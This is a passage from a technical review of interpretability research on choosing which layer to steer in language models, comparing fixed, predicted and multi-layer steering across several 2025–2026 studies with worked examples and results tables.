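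In most models, the best layer for copying came earlier for simple pattern-copying tasks than for the others. In Llama 2 70B, the best layers for all tasks were between 39 and 43, a span of only 5 of its 80 layers. If the spread grew with the number of layers, this model should have had the widest spread because it was the deepest. Size alone is unlikely to explain the exception, because the similarly large Falcon 40B had a normal spread. These results are based on averages for whole tasks, so the best layers for single prompts could still vary more.

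Prompts whose sensitivity curves peak at the same layer can still depend on different parts of that layer. In Pythia-2.8B, some attention heads helped retrieve the city only for particular city names, such as "Cusco".

### Could deeper models just repeat similar layers?

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose a different account of what extra layers do. They found that a model's prediction error falls in inverse proportion to its depth. They think this is probably because many layers do similar jobs and their errors average out, rather than because extra layers divide a smooth process into finer steps.

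If they are right, an effect in the middle of a model could be distributed on every prompt, with each layer contributing less as the model gets deeper and no exact sequence to stretch. This would also explain why Lad and colleagues found that losing a layer did less harm in deeper models, and why swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. But stretching would explain both results too, since neighbouring layers in a deeper model would each take a smaller step.

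Swapping layers that are further apart would be more informative. If the middle layers do similar jobs, swapping layers 20 and 40 of a 64-layer model should do little damage. If they carry out a stretched sequence, the same swap should do much more.

### Differences between model families

Two models may differ for reasons unrelated to depth. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods compress examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, into a vector. The team inserted this vector at each layer in turn, in prompts without examples, and measured accuracy over a set of test prompts.

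The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks. With task vectors, one of the methods, accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across layers, so a layer chosen because it worked in another model could easily fail. Some models did not respond well at any layer. Even at the best layer, task vectors reached 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples in only 35% of model-task combinations. A low curve may therefore mean that the method doesn't suit the model, so it isn't evidence that the effect is spread thinly over many layers.

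Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the number of layers, the number of attention heads and several other features of the models, but found no clear pattern. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to imitate another model. The logit lens gave its top token a probability of almost 1 even in early layers, unlike in the other models they examined. These results are averages over prompts, so they don't show how much the best layer varies within a model. Gadgil and colleagues found that it varies from input to input.

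Models from related families can also differ. Csordás and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B combined information from earlier tokens only from around layer 40 of 64 onward, mostly in a single layer. The smaller Qwen3 models behaved more like Llama. A sharp peak at layer 40 in the 32B model would therefore be weak evidence that peaks generally get narrower in deeper models.

The measurement method can also shift the apparent depth. Li and Subramani plotted the relative depth of their circuits in five models and found that most components were in the later layers. But on the same models and tasks, one of their two attribution methods selected more components from earlier layers than the other. If a small model's curve comes from one method and a large model's curve from the other, a shift between them could therefore be caused by the methods rather than the models.

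None of these studies measured how the width of single prompts' curves changes with the number of layers. The GPT-2 family, which has versions with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, would be a good place to start. All four models could run the same John-and-Mary prompts, because even GPT-2 small can do that task.

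## Choosing a layer to intervene on when the best layer differs by prompt

When sensitivity peaks at different layers for different prompts, the share of prompts on which steering at one fixed layer fails depends on how close that layer has to be to a prompt's peak for steering to work.

In the 32-layer example, suppose steering changes a prompt's answer when the effect is at least 0.3, which happens within two layers of that prompt's peak. Steering at layer 16 then works on prompts that peak at layers 14 to 18, which are 5 of the 17 depths, or about 29% of prompts. No other single layer does better. If the effect is distributed instead, every prompt has an effect of about 0.18 at layer 16, so steering at this strength changes no answers.

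Raising the intervention strength distinguishes distributed computation from shifted peaks, assuming the effect grows in proportion to strength. If the computation is distributed, doubling the strength raises the effect to about 0.35 on every prompt and changes all the answers. If the peaks are shifted, doubling changes no additional answers, because the effect three layers from a peak rises only from 0.11 to 0.22. A researcher can run this check at a single layer by counting how many answers change at each strength, as long as the stronger intervention doesn't garble the output.

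### Thirteen behaviours in two chat models

Gadgil and colleagues tested whether the best steering layer depends on the prompt. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40, on 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each set was about a behaviour such as narcissism, openness or willingness to accept a new goal. They measured steerability, the slope of the model's response as steering strength increases. A negative value means steering pushes the model away from the wanted answer.

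They first prove that the best layer can depend on the input, using a tiny constructed model with four possible input tokens. Layer 1 gives each token a vector of two numbers, layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero, and layer 3 computes the logits. A formula then turns the logits into a score for the behaviour. Adding the averaged steering vector changes the score as follows:

| Input | Without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
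|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Token 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Token 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. Raising the first number always raises the score. The score falls as the second number goes from 0 to 4, stays level until 12 and then rises. Tokens 1 and 3 have a negative second number at layer 1, which layer 2 turns into zero with or without the −6, so the −6 does no harm. Adding 4 at layer 2 changes that zero to 4, which lowers the score. Tokens 2 and 4 have a second number of 16, so adding 4 at layer 2 raises their score and subtracting 6 at layer 1 lowers it.

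If the four tokens are equally common, intervening on layer 2 gains 2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for layer 1. Layer 2 is the obvious choice for a fixed layer, but it lowers the score on half the inputs. Using the better layer for each token would raise the average gain to 3.5 points.

This proves that the best layer can vary, but doesn't explain why it varies in real models. The constructed score falls and then rises as one logit increases, whereas steerability on a multiple-choice question is computed from the difference between two logits. But real models have many nonlinear layers in which something similar could happen.

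For each behaviour in the real models, Gadgil and colleagues took the layer with the highest mean steerability as the fixed layer. The best layer for each prompt was an average of 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Steering each prompt at its own best layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

The distances are similar to those in the 32-layer example, where the peaks are an average of 4.2 layers from layer 16. But the gains in Llama and Qwen are much smaller than in the example, where using each prompt's best layer raises the average effect from 0.18 to 0.80, or by about 350%. The fixed layers in Llama and Qwen must therefore have worked fairly well on many prompts whose best layer was elsewhere.

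### Predicting the layer from the prompt

To find a prompt's best layer this way, a researcher must already know the wanted answer and steer at every layer in turn. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a predictor that needs only the prompt. An OpenAI embedding model turns the prompt into a vector, from which a small neural network predicts the best layer. They trained a separate network for each behaviour on 40% of its prompts, tested it on 50%, and used the remaining 10% for tuning.

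They tried the predictor with the usual averaged steering vector and with vectors that another small network computes for each prompt. They also repeated the experiment on the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. The last two columns show the share of prompts with positive steerability.

| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Share positive, fixed | Share positive, predicted |
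|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, averaged | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, per prompt | 2.098 | 2.363 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, averaged | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, per prompt | 1.888 | 2.071 | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, averaged | 0.229 | 0.985 | 52.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, per prompt | 0.873 | 0.982 | 77.5% | 79.5% |

Predicting the layer helped in every row, and by far the most for the averaged vector in Qwen3-32B. But in that model, a fixed layer with a different vector for each prompt worked almost as well, with a steerability of 0.873. So most prompts could respond to steering at a fixed layer, given a suitable vector, although the fixed layer may have differed between the two kinds of vector because the researchers chose each separately. A prompt's steering curve can therefore be low at some layer because the averaged vector doesn't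 suit that prompt there, even if the model is sensitive at that layer.

Gadgil and colleagues also tested longer answers, using pairs in which one answer was more truthful or safer than the other. With the averaged vector, predicting the layer instead of using a fixed one raised steerability towards truthfulness from 0.715 to 0.830 in Llama-2 and from 0.340 to 1.968 in Qwen3-32B. For safety, it rose from −0.045 to 0.857 in Llama-2, from 5.044 to 5.982 in Qwen-1.5 and from 0.195 to 0.814 in Qwen3-32B. The paper lists the same truthfulness figures for Qwen-1.5 as for Llama-2, probably because of a copying error. When the prompts included extra instructions, Qwen-1.5 scored between 1.09 and 1.39 with the fixed layer. The only decline was for truthfulness in Qwen-1.5 with per-prompt vectors, from 2.722 to 2.575, which was within the margin of error.

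Although the average safety scores improved, steering still failed to favour the safer answer on almost half of the prompts. The share with positive steerability rose only from 48% to 56% in Llama-2 and from 53% to 55% in Qwen3-32B. These scores compare the probabilities of two prepared answers. GPT-5.5's ratings of the models' own writing showed no substantial loss of fluency or coherence, but did not cover truthfulness or safety.

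### Why the predictor gains so much less

When Gadgil and colleagues chose the best layer for each prompt after the fact, the averaged vector's steerability rose by 55% in Llama-2 and 86% in Qwen-1.5. Predicting the layer raised it by 19% and 12%, respectively. Selection bias, imperfect prediction and flat per-prompt curves could each contribute to the gap.

Choosing the highest of 32 or 40 values favours layers that happen to be high for one exact wording. The gain is real for that wording, but it may disappear when someone rephrases the question, in which case no method could have predicted it. Flat curves with enough wording-specific variation would match the Llama results. Suppose that 15 layers centred on the fixed one work equally well on average, and that their effects on a single prompt vary independently with a standard deviation of 32% of the mean. On average, a prompt's highest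 layer is then 3.7 layers from the fixed one, and its effect is about 55% larger.

In that case, though, a predicted layer would do no better than the fixed one. The improvement on test prompts shows that at least some of the variation is predictable.

Predicting the best layer was also difficult. The network was trained on about 400 prompts per behaviour and had to choose among an average of 24 candidate layers in Llama and 35 in Qwen. Its accuracy was about 45% for truthfulness and 40% for safety. A prediction that is off by a layer or two still has some value. In the 32-layer example, a predictor whose errors are spread evenly from two layers too early to two too late would give an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.80 for perfect prediction and 0.18 for layer 16.

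Some layers were best for only one training prompt, which made them hard to learn. Gadgil and colleagues tried relabeling each prompt with whichever of its two or three best layers was most often the best across prompts. This raised steerability only a little further, to 1.538 in Llama and 1.747 in Qwen, so rare labels probably explain little of the gap.

If several layers nearly tie on a prompt, the best-layer label is close to arbitrary and its distance from the fixed layer means little. Gadgil and colleagues don't report the widths of the per-prompt curves, but they do report that, on average, each prompt's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer and the fourth-best did not. In the flat case above, the best seven would beat it, and in the 32-layer example the best five would. So the real curves probably have only a few good layers each, often including the fixed layer.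 Checking whether those few layers are adjacent would show whether a prompt has one peak or several.

The layer sweep already contains the data for measuring the widths. Testing for selection would take a second sweep, on reworded prompts, as the held-out half.

### Layers that depend on the wanted answer

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found less to gain from choosing a single layer for each prompt. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B towards six traits, using questions with the answer "Yes" or "No". Averaged over the traits, the probability of the wanted answer in Llama-3 was:

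- 77.6% without steering
- 85.3% at the best fixed layer for each trait
- 87.0% at a layer predicted from the prompt
- 87.5% at the best layer for each prompt

The best fixed layer gave 7.8 of the possible 9.9 points. For any given trait, only three to seven layers were ever the best one, excluding prompts on which the model already assigned the wanted answer a probability of at least 99%. Part of the contrast with Gadgil and colleagues may come from measuring probabilities, which can hide differences between layers that logits would show.

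They also steered at three layers at once and tested prompts with layers chosen for other prompts. In Llama-3, steering each prompt at its own best three layers gave an average gain of 32.5 points. Using the best three layers for another prompt with the same wanted answer gave 29.0. The gain fell much more when the other prompt had the opposite wanted answer. For one trait, it dropped from 30.0 points with layers from a same-answer prompt to 13.0 with layers from an opposite-answer prompt.

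A good part of the benefit therefore comes from treating "Yes" and "No" prompts differently, which requires only one set of layers for each group. The desired answer isn't known in advance when the model is in use, but a simple classifier inferred it correctly for about 97% of test prompts.

The fall from 32.5 to 29.0 can't rule out that the differences between prompts are a product of selection, though Nelwan and Wicaksono take it as evidence that they aren't. Each prompt's own layers were the best of 4,960 combinations on that same prompt, so they would do better than another prompt's layers even if the differences were random. The small size of the loss is more informative. Another prompt's layers kept 89% of the gain in Llama-3 and 68% in Aya.

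Numerical noise is a minor problem here. Repeating the same single-layer calculation changed the best layer for only 3% of these prompts, always between layers that were nearly tied. Rewording the prompts would be a more demanding test.

### Detecting a behaviour and changing it

The best layer for steering a behaviour can be far from the layer where the behaviour is easiest to detect. Choosing a layer by detection would take less compute, since it needs no steered runs, but it can lead to the wrong layer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. A model may still carry information about a behaviour after the layers where changing that information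 would affect the answer. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the layers where tracing locates a fact and the layers where editing it works best.

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared single layers with all layers combined across 15 tasks and ten models. The single layer that performed best on validation data was better at detection on held-out data than all layers combined in 83.7% of comparisons. For interventions, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

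A distributed effect would produce this pattern, but so could the way the researchers chose layers. They picked each layer for detection and then intervened there, so they may never have tried the best layer for intervention. The kind of vector mattered more. Vectors built from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the model's state, changed behaviour about twice as much as the usual averaged vectors. That advantage largely disappeared when they did not select a layer.

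### Finding a good fixed layer cheaply

Even a layer that is fixed across prompts may need to be chosen separately for each task. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studied four tasks in three models and found that the most effective layer depended on the task. On three of the four tasks, the averaged vector pushed the wrong way at most layers.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) shortened the search by ranking layers by how well they separate examples of a behaviour from counterexamples. The score is the distance between the two group averages along the steering vector, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It uses only the states used to build the vector. They tested it on five behaviours in three models, where a full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs. Searching only the top-ranked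 layer took five runs and gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement, while searching the top three took 15 runs and gave 97%.

Choosing the top-ranked layer did not work equally well in every case. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, the top-ranked layer reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the best layer. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the top-ranked layer lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference of only two answers out of 50 test questions.

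Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, had worse results with a similar measure of separation. In three of their five models, the layers it selected did worse than a random choice, though two of the differences were small. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering based on this measure lowered the probability of the desired answer from 64.3% to 61.1%. Their own score, which favours layers where the differences between paired examples vary more, beat random choice in all five models, by 0.1 to 3.4 points.

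The two studies may disagree because Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer and left out the earliest layers, while Nguyen and colleagues used the same strength at every layer. Separation may be a reasonable guide to choosing a layer only with such precautions.

Both methods select the layer with the best average, so neither can correct for peaks that shift between prompts. Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict whether steering would succeed on a single example from where that example's state lay between the two groups. This worked for multiple-choice behaviours with well-separated groups but was inconsistent for longer, open-ended answers.

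### Steering at several layers

Steering at several layers can reach prompts that a single fixed layer misses. In the 32-layer example, layers 11, 16 and 21 together reach 15 of the 17 depths, or 88% of prompts, if the vectors at the other layers do no harm.

Steering at more than one layer sometimes works better than steering at a single layer. With averaged vectors, Gadgil and colleagues raised steerability from 1.502 to 1.746 in Llama-2 and from 1.675 to 2.094 in Qwen-1.5 by using the top two predicted layers instead of one. Adding a third reduced it slightly. With per-prompt vectors, using two layers cut Llama-2's steerability by about half, from 2.363 to 1.192. On the longer answers, using two or three layers usually helped.

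Intervening on an extra layer also increases the total strength of the intervention. To show that a gain comes from covering more depths, a study would need to compare intervening on two layers with intervening on one layer at double strength.

Nelwan and Wicaksono show how steering at a fixed set of layers can fail. In Llama-3, steering at the layer with the strongest average effect gave 85.3%, but steering at the top three layers together gave 81.9%, and three of the six traits fell below their unsteered level. On one trait, the model's written explanations often became incoherent. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 30 severe cases with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five.

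Choosing up to five layers for each prompt, and stopping when another layer no longer helped, avoided nearly all of these cases. The paper presents its top three layers as an upper limit for fixed sets, but another fixed set, chosen without access to the answers, did better on four of the six traits for Llama-3. Layers that work well alone may not work well together, so a better fixed set might narrow the gap with per-prompt selection.

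A fixed intervention can also raise accuracy in some subjects while lowering it in others. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) amplified highly active neurons in 21 layers of Qwen2.5-3B. Overall accuracy on a general knowledge test rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, but while chemistry rose 5.3 points, philosophy fell 5.0. In their main experiment, a trained network that adjusted the intervention for each question raised accuracy from 31.4% to 38.4%. But that network learned from correct answers and varied both which neurons to amplify and by how much, so the gain can't be attributed to layer choice alone.

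### Costs and risks of each option

Gadgil and colleagues' sweep over layers took seven hours per behaviour for Llama-2 and eleven for Qwen-1.5. Choosing a fixed layer and training a predictor to choose one for each prompt both require that sweep. With the averaged vector, training the predictor took less than a second more, and using it added 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per prompt.

| Option | Extra cost | Data needed | Main risk |
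|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layer | None after the sweep | Prompts with known wanted answers | Weak or harmful on prompts with a different best layer |
| One layer per group | Little, as the same sweep serves all groups | A group label for every prompt, including new ones | Peaks still vary within groups, and some labels are wrong |
| A predicted layer | Brief training and a short delay per prompt | Several hundred prompts per behaviour | Rare layers and unfamiliar prompts |
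| Several fixed layers | Tests of layers in combination | Prompts with known wanted answers | Too strong a push and incoherent text |

In the 32-layer example, using one layer for the place prompts and another for the person prompts would together reach 10 of the 17 depths, or 59% of prompts. This is twice as many as one fixed layer reaches, but well below the 88% for three layers at once.

The sweep's per-prompt results can guide the choice. If the fixed layer works nearly as well as each prompt's best layer, there is little reason to use a more complicated method. If the best layers work much better and stay the same when prompts are reworded, it is worth training a predictor to choose the layer. If rewording changes the best layer, a predictor will have trouble learning it, and a moderate intervention at a few well-spaced layers is a better option.
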